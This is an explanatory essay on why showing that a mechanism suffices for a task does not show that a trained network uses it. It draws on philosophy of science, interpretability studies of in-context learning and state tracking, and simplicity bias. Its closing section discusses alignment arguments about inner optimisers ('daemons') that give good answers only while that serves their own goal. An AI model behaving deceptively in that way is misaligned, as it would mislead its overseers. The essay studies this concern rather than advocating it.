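# Confusing what a task minimally requires with what a model actually does

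## The inference from task to mechanism

The neural networks behind current artificial intelligence learn from examples instead of following steps that a person wrote, so researchers have to work out afterwards how a network does a task. One common approach is to show that some procedure, often the smallest one possible, would be enough for the task, and then describe the network as if it followed that procedure. This inference can matter a lot in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. For example, someone might argue that a model is safe because its task requires no planning, and so the model does none. That doesn't follow, because most tasks can be done in more than one way, and the model may plan even if it doesn't have to.

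### Tasks, mechanisms and networks

A *task* is a set of inputs together with the outputs that count as correct. A *mechanism* is the sequence of internal steps by which a particular system gets from input to output. The definition of a task deliberately leaves out the inside of the system. Aliya Rumana (2025) develops a conception of this sort in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, on which the situation determines which responses are right, whatever produces them. Philosophers of science use "mechanism" in a slightly richer sense, to mean a set of entities and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) adopt this sense for neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*.

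Take the question "is 347 + 586 even?", and let the task be the same question for every pair of three-digit numbers. Here are three mechanisms that do it:

- *Last digits.* Look at the 7 and the 6. One is odd and the other even, so the sum is odd and the answer is no.
- *Full addition.* 7 + 6 is 13, write 3 and carry 1; 4 + 8 + 1 is 13, write 3 and carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. The sum is 933, which ends in an odd digit, so the answer is no.
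- *A stored table.* Keep a yes or a no for each of the 810,000 ordered pairs, and look up the entry for 347 and 586.

The three agree on every pair in the task, so someone who sees only questions and answers cannot tell them apart, however many questions they ask.

Each of these is a *sufficient mechanism*, meaning that a system that had it would produce the correct outputs. A *minimal sufficient mechanism* is the smallest or simplest one by some stated measure, and which one that is depends on the measure. The table is close to minimal in steps, since it takes a single look-up, but it stores far more information than the last-digit rule. A *necessary condition* is a property that every system able to do the task must have.

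A neural network does arithmetic in layers. The input, here the text of the question, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called *weights*, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, such as turning negative results into zero. The results are the layer's *activations*, which go on to the next layer. *Training* sets the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this over many examples. The resulting network is called a *model*. Its weights stay the same from one question to the next, while its activations change. The error depends only on the outputs, so a network that adds in full and one that reads last digits get the same score on the parity question.

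### Three inferences

The *necessity inference* is the argument that a model has property X because every system that does the task has X and the model does the task. The argument is valid, but both premises need some care. Changing 347 to 348 flips the correct answer from no to yes, so any system that gets both questions right must give answers that depend on whether the first number ends in an odd digit. This does not require some part of the system to register the last digit on its own, because a lookup table indexed by entire numbers has no such part. The second premise requires the model to do the task without error. A model that is right on 99% of pairs still fails on about 8,100 of them, so a result about perfect solvers does not cover it.

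The *sufficiency inference* is the argument that if mechanism M would be enough for a task, and a model does the task, then the model uses M. This is invalid, and the parity question is a counterexample. The last-digit rule is enough to answer it, but a model that does the full addition also gets every answer right without using that rule.

The *minimality inference* is that because M is the least that would be enough for the task, the model does nothing beyond M. This is invalid too, because a model might apply the last-digit rule and also work out 933.

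Either of two premises would repair the sufficiency inference. The first, the *uniqueness premise*, is that no other mechanism fits. If that is true, M is necessary, and the argument becomes a necessity inference. Whether a mechanism fits can depend on facts about the system as well as the task. For example, a network with a few hundred weights can't store 810,000 separate entries, which rules out the table but not full addition. A uniqueness claim also needs a level of description. Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms and that no single level is the true one. The claim "the answer comes from the last digits" covers both a rule about odd and even numbers and a ten-by-ten table of digit pairs, so it is easier to defend than either of those but less informative.

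The *selection premise* is that training produces M rather than any of the other mechanisms that fit. This is an empirical claim about a training procedure, and it may be usually but not always true. There is some evidence that training favours simple mechanisms in certain settings. Anyone who relies on the premise needs evidence about the kind of network and training in question, and that evidence cannot come from the task.

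Neither premise is enough to support the minimality inference. Suppose training selects the last-digit rule for parity questions. A general language model is also asked questions like what 347 + 586 is, so it has machinery for adding, and nothing prevents that machinery from running when the question is only about parity. Its result might feed into the answer or go unused. Researchers have found networks in which several circuits compete over one behaviour. Strengthening the uniqueness premise doesn't help either. To exclude M plus something else, the premise would have to be that M fails at the task when an idle step is added, which is false for practically any task because an idle step doesn't change the output. The minimality inference needs the premise that training removes whatever the task does not require and that the model has no other use for it. Without that premise, someone has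 to search the rest of the network for other mechanisms. This is a difficulty for safety work, where the worry is usually about what else the model is computing.

### How-possibly and how-actually

Philosophers knew about the sufficiency inference long before language models existed. In the 1950s William Dray, writing about explanation in history, distinguished explanations of how an event could have happened from explanations of why it did. Carl Craver later drew a related distinction in neuroscience, between how-possibly models, which describe parts and activities that would produce a phenomenon if they existed, and how-actually models, which describe the parts and activities that do produce it.

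David Marr's work on the retina in *Vision* (1982) is a good example, which Rumana analyzes in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*. The task is to mark the places in an image that come from physical edges. Marr's solution blurs the image to remove noise and then finds the points where the second derivative of brightness crosses zero. He thought it implausible that a single neuron could compute this directly, so he devised a circuit of retinal ganglion cells, the cells that carry signals out of the eye. The circuit would approximate the computation and was consistent with what physiologists knew about these cells, but he had no direct evidence that they were wired that way. Rumana calls this a "task-to-mechanism inference" and treats the circuit as only a possible explanation.

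The same task can be solved in other ways. Machine vision now tends to use a method John Canny published in 1986, partly because Marr's method misses rounded edges and responds to glare. Marr had also inferred the retina's task partly from recordings of the same cells he was trying to explain, which respond most strongly to edges, so some of the agreement between the circuit and the task was there from the start. To avoid this, Rumana proposes studying cases where researchers can describe the task and the mechanism independently.

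### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether mental images are stored as something like pictures or as abstract propositions, the format also used for verbal facts. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, John Anderson (1978) argued, with a proof, that no behavioural experiment could settle the question.

Let E be the process that encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T the process that transforms one representation into another, and D the process that turns the last one into a response. An observer sees the stimulus and the response, which is D(T(E(S))). Now take a second format for representations, and let f be a translation from the first format into the second. Anderson requires that f be one-to-one and that a computable procedure reverse it, so that the second format keeps every distinction the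 first one makes. Build a second system out of these processes:

E\* = f∘E,  T\* = f∘T∘f⁻¹,  D\* = D∘f⁻¹

Put them together and each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it:

D\*∘T\*∘E\* = D∘f⁻¹∘f∘T∘f⁻¹∘f∘E = D∘T∘E

The second system gives the same response as the first to every stimulus. It also goes through matching steps in the same order, so it can reproduce the first system's reaction times if its operations can run at the right speed.

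T\* can look contrived, because it translates back into the old format, does the old operation there, and translates forward again. Anderson answers this objection with an example from experiments in which people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. The picture model represents the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates it in small steps until it is upright, and then compares it with a stored grid. The propositional model represents the letter as a list of line segments with their lengths and their angles to an axis. Taken literally, T\* would turn the list into a grid, rotate the grid, and convert it back to a list. But only the angle of orientation changes in the list, and a system can change that number directly, so the propositional model can mimic the picture model without being any clumsier.

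In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Frederick Hayes-Roth replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, and listed five fallacies, including the claim that behavioural data cannot distinguish alternative models. Memory experiments do seem to distinguish mechanisms that give identical answers. In a 1969 study that Rumana discusses, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then asked whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long to answer whether or not the number had been on the list. Someone who stops at the first match should be quicker, on average, when the number is on the list, so Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list before answering.

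That is a gain over looking at answers alone, but it depends on an assumption about how long each comparison takes. Anderson's mimic can match the timing data by adjusting the speeds of its processes. An experiment, as Anderson showed, tests a representation together with the processes that work on it, never the representation by itself. The parity example is easier than Anderson's case. The last-digit rule discards the 34 and the 58, so it does not preserve the distinctions that full addition keeps, and the two mechanisms have no step-by-step match. They share outputs only because the discarded digits don't affect parity. Evidence about intermediate steps could therefore tell them apart.

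Anderson thought that watching the brain operate on pictures or on propositions would settle the matter, but he doubted that physiology offered anything close to that. He was not persuaded by the then-popular argument that differences between the brain's two hemispheres showed separate visual and verbal codes, because propositions about visual things might simply be stored on the right and propositions about verbal things on the left. In an artificial network, unlike in a brain, researchers can record every activation. But the recordings are unlabeled numbers, and researchers still have to establish what each one represents and what the later layers do with it.

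### Morgan's canon and parsimony

An earlier form of the minimality inference comes from the study of animals. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan argued that one should never credit an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Psychologists still call this Morgan's canon. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* distinguishes two principles, both called Ockham's razor. If A explains the facts, one asserts A under both principles, but leaves B open under the "razor of silence" and denies B under the "razor of denial". The encyclopedia interprets Morgan's canon as a razor of denial. For the parity question, one would conclude under the razor of silence that the model reads the last digits. Under the razor of denial, one would also conclude that it does not do the sum, which is the minimality inference.

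Morgan was more careful than his reputation suggests. He wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", and in the 1903 edition he allowed higher processes wherever there is independent evidence that the animal has them. He illustrated the error with a chronometer that has a mind and studies other timepieces without being able to open them. It sees hands going round a dial and infers a mainspring and a balance wheel, since those are the only works it knows. It would never think of the weights and pendulum in a kitchen clock. A researcher who has built one neat solution to a task is in much the same position when inferring how a model does it.

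Elliott Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, asked what could justify the canon. Probability theory guarantees that "there are at least two apples in the basket" is no more probable than "there is at least one", because two apples include one. It does not guarantee that exactly two is less probable than exactly one, or exactly one less probable than none, which would take evidence about baskets. Likewise, if having the higher faculty requires having the lower, "this animal has at least the lower faculty" is at least as probable as "it has at least the higher one too". But "it has only the lower faculty" is a different hypothesis, and calling it simpler does not make it more probable than the hypothesis that the animal has both.

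Sober does find a use for simplicity in a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. Akaike's estimate of how well a model will predict new data is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the old data at its best fit, minus the number of adjustable parameters. Sober illustrates this with invented counts of lung cancer per thousand people: 50 among smokers exposed to asbestos, 30 for smoking alone, 20 for asbestos alone and 3 for neither. A model in which the two causes interact needs four parameters and fits perfectly. A model that just adds their effects needs three and fits almost as well. On these counts, dropping the interaction lowers the log-probability by about 0.05 but reduces the penalty by 1, so the additive model scores better. That is a good reason to use it for prediction, but it gives little reason to conclude that smoking and asbestos do not interact. Sober says explicitly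 that the score can favour a model everyone knows to be false. This kind of parsimony therefore does not address what happens inside a network.

Different kinds of parsimony can also conflict. According to the OECS entry on the canon, the hypothesis with the fewest evolutionary changes may involve more mental processes. Similarly, the shortest procedure for the parity question needs the most storage.

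Morgan did have his own evolutionary argument for the canon, which Sober long thought failed. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) now call it good, given two assumptions Morgan held: an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. They do not defend the canon itself. The second assumption is strong because it requires selection to prevent faculties that bring no new advantage from evolving, as well as to favour useful ones. Such arguments are weak when they consider only one behaviour, since a faculty that brings no advantage there may have evolved because it helped with another. Similarly, adding machinery that doesn't help a model with the task under study may still be useful because people also ask the model for sums.

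### What a task analysis is good for

Studying the task is still worthwhile. Williams and colleagues accept that success at a task does not show how a model achieves it, but they object to setting behaviour aside. Behaviour constrains hypotheses about mechanism, particularly when experimenters examine edge cases and patterns of breakdown as well as scoring answers. If the parity question uses four-digit numbers, a table built for three digits has no entry for them, while the other two mechanisms still work. Anderson similarly defends building models that one cannot prove unique, because many models will not generate the right predictions at all, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes all its equivalents.

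Marr went further and held that even a complete description of the cells would not fully explain vision. Rumana defends a version of this view, on which a full explanation of a performance needs both a task analysis and a mechanistic explanation. The task analysis gives the constraints a mechanism must satisfy to succeed, and the mechanistic explanation describes how the activities of its parts produce that success.

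Full addition produces 933 at some stage, and the last-digit rule never produces the 9 in the hundreds place, so an experimenter can search the activations for a trace of that 9. If it is there, the model is doing the sum, and the minimality inference has failed for this model. To test whether the answer comes from the sum, the experimenter has to find a place where the network holds the sum's last digit separately from the digits of the question, change the 3 there to a 4, and see whether "no" becomes "yes". Altering the 9 would not test this, because even a model that adds in full reads only the final digit of the result.

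## Showing that a network could run an algorithm, and whether training finds it

A *construction* is a set of weights chosen by hand to show that a type of network can carry out an algorithm. It proves that the algorithm is sufficient for the task and that the network has the capacity to run it. Because it involves no training, it doesn't show whether training would produce those weights or similar ones.

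The best-known dispute of this kind concerns *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. After "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a model may well continue with "maison", although its weights do not change while it reads. One hypothesis is that the model runs *gradient descent*, the error-reducing procedure that developers use to train networks, on the examples as it reads them. If so, training has produced a second optimiser inside the model. Alignment researchers worry about this because an inner optimiser might pursue something other than what the developers trained the model for.

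### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Nearly all language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits its input into pieces called *tokens*, holds a vector for each, and moves information between them in *attention* layers. An attention layer uses three weight matrices to turn each token's vector into a key, a query and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, then adds up the values, weighted by those dot products. It multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix P and adds the result to the token's vector. Standard layers also apply a function called softmax, which turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to one, while *linear attention* omits this step.

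von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, built a linear attention layer for linear regression. The prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each y is a hidden matrix times x, followed by a new x whose y the network has to predict. To solve this by gradient descent, one starts from a guess W₀ for the hidden matrix and changes it by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

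where η is the step size. The layer gets the same result by changing the tokens, each of which holds one pair, eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ). Linear attention updates a token by

eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ (W_V eᵢ)(W_K eᵢ)ᵀ(W_Q eⱼ)

and the hand-chosen matrices, written in blocks for the x part and the y part with a semicolon between rows, are

W_K = W_Q = [ I 0 ; 0 0 ],  W_V = [ 0 0 ; W₀ −I ],  P = (η/N) I

The key and query matrices keep x and discard y. The value matrix turns each example into its prediction error, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ. The layer multiplies each error by the dot product of xᵢ and xⱼ, adds up the products and scales the sum by η/N. The result is exactly −ΔW xⱼ. The y slot of the new token starts at −W₀x, so it ends at −(W₀ + ΔW)x. Flipping the sign gives the prediction of a model after one gradient step.

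For example, suppose W₀ = 0, the prompt contains (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new x is 3. The errors are −2 and −4 and the dot products are 3 and 6, so the sum is −6 − 24 = −30. With η = 0.4 and N = 2, the slot becomes −6 and the prediction is 6, which is right because y is 2x. But the textbook formula for the best-fitting slope, Σxy/Σx² = 10/5 = 2, also predicts 6 without any gradient step. As von Oswald and colleagues point out, when W₀ is zero the layer's own sum can also be described as a form of kernel smoothing, which adds up the known answers weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one.

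They also trained a single linear attention layer on freshly generated regression prompts, with ten examples each, and compared it with the one they had built by hand. After a simple rescaling, the two sets of weights looked the same. A layer using the average of the two sets did as well as either, and the trained and hand-built layers got worse in the same way on inputs outside the training range. This is good evidence about how the trained layer works, because the comparison covers the weights as well as the outputs.

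There is also a mathematical reason for the match. Mahankali and colleagues proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) that, for a single layer of linear attention, the weights with the lowest error implement one step of gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), Huang, Wang and Lee proved the same for a version of the task in which the network must output the hidden weights themselves, and gave the optimal step size as n/(n + d + 1) for n examples in d dimensions. The uniqueness premise is therefore nearly proven for a network this small.

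The match is looser in larger networks. Trained networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, so von Oswald and colleagues looked for a variant that would fit and found one that also transforms the inputs at each step and has an extra parameter to tune. With ten additional parameters, this variant's predictions matched those of a five-layer network almost perfectly, but averaging the weights now increased the error. A single softmax layer, the kind that real language models use, did not match gradient descent. The paper's formal hypothesis covers transformers trained to predict sequences in general, though von Oswald and colleagues also expected their findings "to only explain a limited part of a complex process".

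### Does a pretrained language model do it?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, replied that this literature conflates two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the equivalence holds for any weights produced by ordinary pretraining and for any well-defined task. A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. The trained networks in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments don't establish the second claim either, because they were trained only on regression prompts, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text.

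Shen and colleagues then looked for the equivalence in LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters. They assumed that x and y each contain 4,096 numbers, the same as LLaMa's token vectors. W_K and W_Q would then each have about 67 million entries, of which 4,096 are ones and the rest, over 99.99%, are zeros. LLaMa's matrices have far fewer zeros, even counting very small numbers as zeros.

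This objection is weaker than it looks, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates in which the construction is written. von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only the products of the matrices have to match the construction. One can multiply W_K by any invertible matrix, adjust W_Q to compensate, and get the same layer with fewer zeros. A language model also doesn't have to store x in the first half of a vector and y in the second, and if it mixes them, the remaining zeros can disappear too. A better test would use a property that doesn't depend on the coordinates, such as the number of independent directions to which the product of W_K and W_Q responds. Shen and colleagues also observe that GPT-J, another language model, keeps its in-context ability during training while its weights continue to drift. This is weak evidence too, since many different weights can implement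 the same mechanism.

Their argument from order is harder to answer. Gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities changed substantially. An earlier construction by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues handles examples one at a time, so order could matter there. Shen and colleagues therefore also tested two order-sensitive training methods, and in-context learning was still much more sensitive than either. So LLaMa-7B does not run exactly this algorithm. But Shen and colleagues' definition of equivalence requires identical outputs on every input, so the model could still run something close to it, such as a version that gives later examples more weight.

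They also fine-tuned LLaMa-7B, continuing its training on the examples, and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those after in-context learning. The overlap was smaller than between two in-context runs that used the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on the news task, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. But fine-tuning seven billion parameters is very different from taking a gradient step on a small regression model inside the network. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer. They acknowledge that they could not search every place where an internal model might be, and that the universal claim they tested may be too strong.

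*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) had already distinguished gradient descent on a small internal model from fine-tuning of the whole network. Damai Dai and colleagues had reported that examples in a prompt change a language model's attention outputs in much the same direction as fine-tuning on them does. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with untrained networks, which cannot learn in context. On one set of film reviews, the similarity was 0.05 for the trained model and 0.09 for the untrained one, where 1 means identical directions. The results varied by dataset and measure, and the trained model sometimes scored far higher on one measure of attention patterns. But a similarity that random weights can also produce is poor evidence of something the model has learned.

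They also pointed out an architectural obstacle. Fine-tuning changes an early layer using gradients from later layers, while a model reading a prompt can pass information only forwards. When they replaced ordinary fine-tuning with a version in which each layer learns only from what is available at that layer, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

### Later defences of the gradient-descent view

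Later work has supported the gradient-descent view. Huang and colleagues proved that a one-layer linear transformer can learn, through training, to take many gradient steps if it writes down its current estimate after each one and reads it back. However, gradient descent had produced the intermediate estimates in the training data, so the result is evidence that a transformer can learn the procedure from worked examples. We can infer little from it about which procedure a transformer would learn from ordinary text.

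Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved something much more general. Let A(x) be the output of an attention layer for a token x on its own and A(C, x) its output when a context C comes before it. Let W be the first weight matrix after the attention layer. Then the context has the same effect as leaving it out and changing W by

ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

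Multiplying W + ΔW by A(x) confirms this. The ‖A(x)‖² cancels, leaving W A(C, x), which is exactly what the network computes with the context in place. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. Adding the context token by token gives a series of these weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as steps of gradient descent.

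The theorem holds for any weights, including random ones, and for layers other than attention. Dherin and colleagues say that the weight change belongs to a different computation "that is never performed on the hardware". They also acknowledge that any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient descent, by choosing at each step a loss whose gradient is the required change. So the equivalence alone doesn't show whether a network learns from its prompt. The result is similar to Anderson's theorem about mental images, in which a second system with different internal steps gives all the same responses. The paper's experiment on linear regression is more informative. The implied weight changes there pointed in much the same direction as those from actual fine-tuning.

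Researchers don't yet know whether a language model trained on ordinary text runs gradient descent on its prompt. To find out, they would have to find where such a model stores its current estimate of the task, change that estimate, and see whether the predictions change as gradient descent requires.

### Deriving what each algorithm would look like inside

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) made better use of constructions. Their task is like following cups in a shell game: the model reads a series of permutations, or reorderings, of three or five objects and must give the arrangement after each one. They listed four algorithms that a transformer could use, worked out what signatures each would leave inside the model, and then checked trained models for those signatures.

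One test used a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to read some quantity off the activations at a given layer. The algorithms differ in how quickly the current arrangement should become readable:

| Algorithm | How it works | What a probe should find, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one permutation per layer | The share of arrangements it can read grows by a fixed amount |
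| Parallel | Combines everything in a fixed number of layers | All arrangements become readable at a fixed depth |
| Associative | Merges neighbouring blocks, doubling their length at each layer | The share doubles |
| Parity-associative | First finds whether the total reordering is odd or even, then merges blocks for the rest | The share doubles, but parity is readable early on |

(The parity of a permutation is whether it takes an odd or an even number of two-object swaps.)

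A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also ran an *activation patching* test. They changed the first permutation in a series, which changes the final answer. They then restored the original activations at one layer, for the first few positions only, and checked whether the original answer returned. In the associative algorithm, information about the first permutation travels twice as far with each layer, so the number of positions that must be restored should grow exponentially with depth. The other algorithms would produce different patterns.

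Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on series of 100 permutations. Some models showed the associative signature and others the parity-associative one, and the two tests agreed. The researchers found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithms. Other observations fit the same division. In the parity-associative models, some attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) picked out the odd permutations. On longer series, these models kept getting the parity right after they had begun to get the full arrangement wrong.

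Two of these results bear on the premises needed to repair the sufficiency inference. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm, so eliminating every published construction except the associative one would have led to the wrong conclusion about many of the models. A list of known mechanisms is therefore weak support for uniqueness. Selection also varied between runs, and sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed which algorithm the model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had first trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Training a model on parity beforehand made it more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

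The signatures are necessary conditions for each algorithm, but Li and colleagues stress that they are not sufficient. A model could show the associative pattern and still do something more complicated, and they think the exact mechanisms probably are. But these results are better evidence than a construction alone, because each prediction could have failed, and for two of the four algorithms it did.

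### An algorithm or a shortcut, depending on the data

In Li and colleagues' experiments, chance strongly influenced which mechanism a model learned. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where the training data affect this predictably. The input is a graph, a set of points called nodes with edges joining some of them, and the network must identify which pairs of nodes have a path between them.

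A standard algorithm for this takes powers of a matrix A that has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 1 for each node with itself. Each entry of Aᵏ counts the k-step walks between two nodes, so a positive entry means that a path of at most k edges connects them. An attention layer can raise the power quickly because it multiplies three copies of its input. If the input records which nodes lie within distance d of each other, the output can record which lie within 3d. Starting from A, which covers distance 1, L layers can therefore reach distance 3^L.

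Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve every graph whose diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes) is at most 3^L. They also proved that every such network with non-negative weights fails on at least one graph of diameter 3^L + 1. Trained networks with two and three layers were reliable up to distances of 9 and 27, as predicted, even when their weights could be negative.

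But this capacity did not ensure that training would find the algorithm. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on new random graphs. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, it almost never got the whole answer right, although no path in them is longer than 9 edges. Someone who knew the construction and had seen only the scores on random graphs could easily have concluded that the network was taking powers of the matrix.

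The simplified transformer's weights split into two parts. One passes information only between neighbours and computes powers of the adjacency matrix. The other adds up information over the whole graph, which amounts to counting each node's neighbours and predicting that two nodes with many neighbours are connected to each other. That prediction is usually right on random graphs, but it fails when the graph consists of two separate clusters and each node is linked to every other node in its own cluster.

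Both parts grow early in training, and the data then determine which one dominates. Training on graphs with separate components weakens the neighbour-counting rule, because the rule predicts connections that do not exist. Training on connected graphs with a diameter above 3^L strengthens it, because the matrix method can't reach that far and the rule still gives the right answer. Ye and colleagues therefore removed the graphs beyond the network's reach from the training data, and the same two-layer standard transformer then handled the separate chains. Removing too many graphs also caused failures. A network that could reach distance 3, but had trained only on graphs of diameter 2 or less, failed on paths of length 3.

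The proofs about training assume a simplified architecture, nonnegative weights, and equal treatment of all nodes, so the evidence for ordinary transformers comes from the experiments. These show that whether training finds the algorithm can depend on the examples, even when the task and architecture stay the same.

### Parity is easy to state and hard to learn

The opposite problem arises when a network could run a simple algorithm but training rarely finds it. Theorists use *expressivity* for whether suitable weights exist and *trainability* for whether some training procedure can efficiently find them. Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, illustrate the gap with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that does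 this, but according to Hampe and colleagues, successful training has so far needed carefully designed curricula with several stages.

Parity is hard to learn because changing any single digit changes the answer. A network that uses all the digits but one can still do no better than guess, so an almost correct mechanism doesn't reduce the error, and the error gives training little direction. Li and colleagues' models did learn the parity of their permutations, often before anything else. This was probably because their training data included the right answer after every permutation, so the models could learn short series first and then longer ones.

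Hampe and colleagues' own task, dictionary lookup, is a milder case. The network receives a list of keys paired with values and must return the value for a given key. When each key arrives together with its value, their construction needs only one layer and vectors of four numbers. Trained networks also learned this version, but they needed vectors longer than four numbers. So even when training succeeds, it may not produce the smallest network that can do the task.

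### Does training favour simple mechanisms?

Parity also shows that a function can be simple for a person but not for a transformer. The rule fits in one short sentence, and a person can apply it by keeping a running tally. But Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved in 2024 that transformers whose output depends on many parts of the input at once sit at isolated points in the space of possible weights, where small changes to the weights stop them from working. Parity is an extreme case because its output depends on every part of the input.

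On other measures, there is solid evidence that networks favour simple functions. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis (2018) gave random weights to a small network with seven binary inputs. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions from inputs to a yes or a no. If all were equally likely, the same function would almost never appear twice. Instead, simple functions appeared repeatedly, and the probability of a function fell steeply as its complexity rose. Chris Mingard and colleagues later found that, among the functions that fit the training data, gradient-based training tends to reach the same ones that random weights produce most often. In a 2020 paper on the pitfalls of simplicity bias, Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which a simple feature and more complex ones all predicted the answer. The networks could rely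 entirely on the simple feature and ignore the others. This is probably the most direct support for the minimality inference, because the networks left out features they did not need.

Not all networks have this bias. Damien Teney and colleagues (2024) examined networks with random weights and found that the bias toward simple functions comes from particular components, including ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Networks built with other components can be biased toward more complex functions. In the graph experiments, simplicity did not reliably help either, because the neighbour-counting rule is arguably simpler than taking powers of a matrix but gives wrong answers.

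Another problem with using this evidence to support the selection premise is that most of these studies measure the complexity of a *function*, the table of which output goes with which input. The last-digit rule and full addition compute the same function, so they score the same on any such measure. A preference for simple functions can help predict how a network will behave on new inputs, but not which of two mechanisms it uses when both behave identically.

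To choose between them, we would need evidence that training prefers simple mechanisms, and the results are mixed. Li and colleagues' associative algorithm uses one procedure throughout, while the parity-associative algorithm needs two, yet many models learned the latter. It seems plausible that parity is an easy first step and that training took whichever path was available. If so, the outcome depends on the order in which the parts become learnable, which a comparison of the finished mechanisms leaves out.

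### Can the smallest circuit contain an unwanted optimiser?

If training did produce the smallest mechanism for every task, would the result be safe? Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a version of this question in a 2018 post, *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* A circuit here is a network of simple logical operations, and the minimal circuit for a task is the one that uses the fewest. He used "daemon" to mean an unwanted optimiser inside the system that has its own goal and gives good answers only because doing so currently serves that goal.

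Christiano's intuition was that a minimal circuit would not contain a part that computes whether to give a good answer. If the result is always yes, one could remove that part and hard-wire the yes. The new circuit would be smaller and give the same answers, so the original was not minimal. This argument is not a proof, because it assumes that computing whether to give a good answer can be separated from computing the answer itself. The two might share so much machinery that removing one saves nothing.

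Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that for some tasks the minimal circuit would contain such an optimiser. If a task requires good behaviour in a huge number of different environments, a circuit that stores a strategy for each one could be enormous, like the stored table for sums. A circuit that searches for a strategy when it encounters a new environment may be smaller. The search would rank strategies by how well they perform, and it could pick one that performs well for the wrong reasons. Rohin Shah objected that the circuit might instead recognise which kind of environment it is in and apply a built-in strategy. The disagreement is partly about whether searching takes a smaller circuit than storing, which depends on the task.

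Neither argument settles what training produces. Hubinger concludes that such tasks exist, but predicting text may or may not be one of them. Christiano's intuition, even if proved, would apply only to minimal circuits, which ordinary training does not look for. Developers fix the size of a standard network before training, and the network then does the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not the results are useful. An idle step adds no arithmetic, so the error creates no pressure to remove it. Christiano thought the question mattered mainly as an exercise, because realistic training tends to favour mechanisms with a short description over those that need little computation. These can be different mechanisms, since a short program may take a very long time to run. Even a proof that the smallest circuit for a task contains no unwanted optimiser would not rule out a trained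 model doing the task with a circuit ten times as large that does contain one.

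## Proofs of what every successful system must have

A construction proves that at least one system could do a task in a particular way. Other proofs show that every system that does the task has a certain property, and these support the necessity inference that if a model does the task, it has that property. For example, five items can come in 120 orders, and a comparison between two items has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders. Any procedure that sorts five items purely by comparing them therefore makes at least seven comparisons in the worst case. This is a *lower bound*, a proof that some quantity, here the number of comparisons, cannot be less than a given value.

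The argument doesn't refer to the inside of a sorting program, so it covers programs that nobody has written yet. For the same reason, it can't show which procedure a program follows. The bound also applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. A program that puts numbered cards into numbered slots sorts them without comparing any two cards, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

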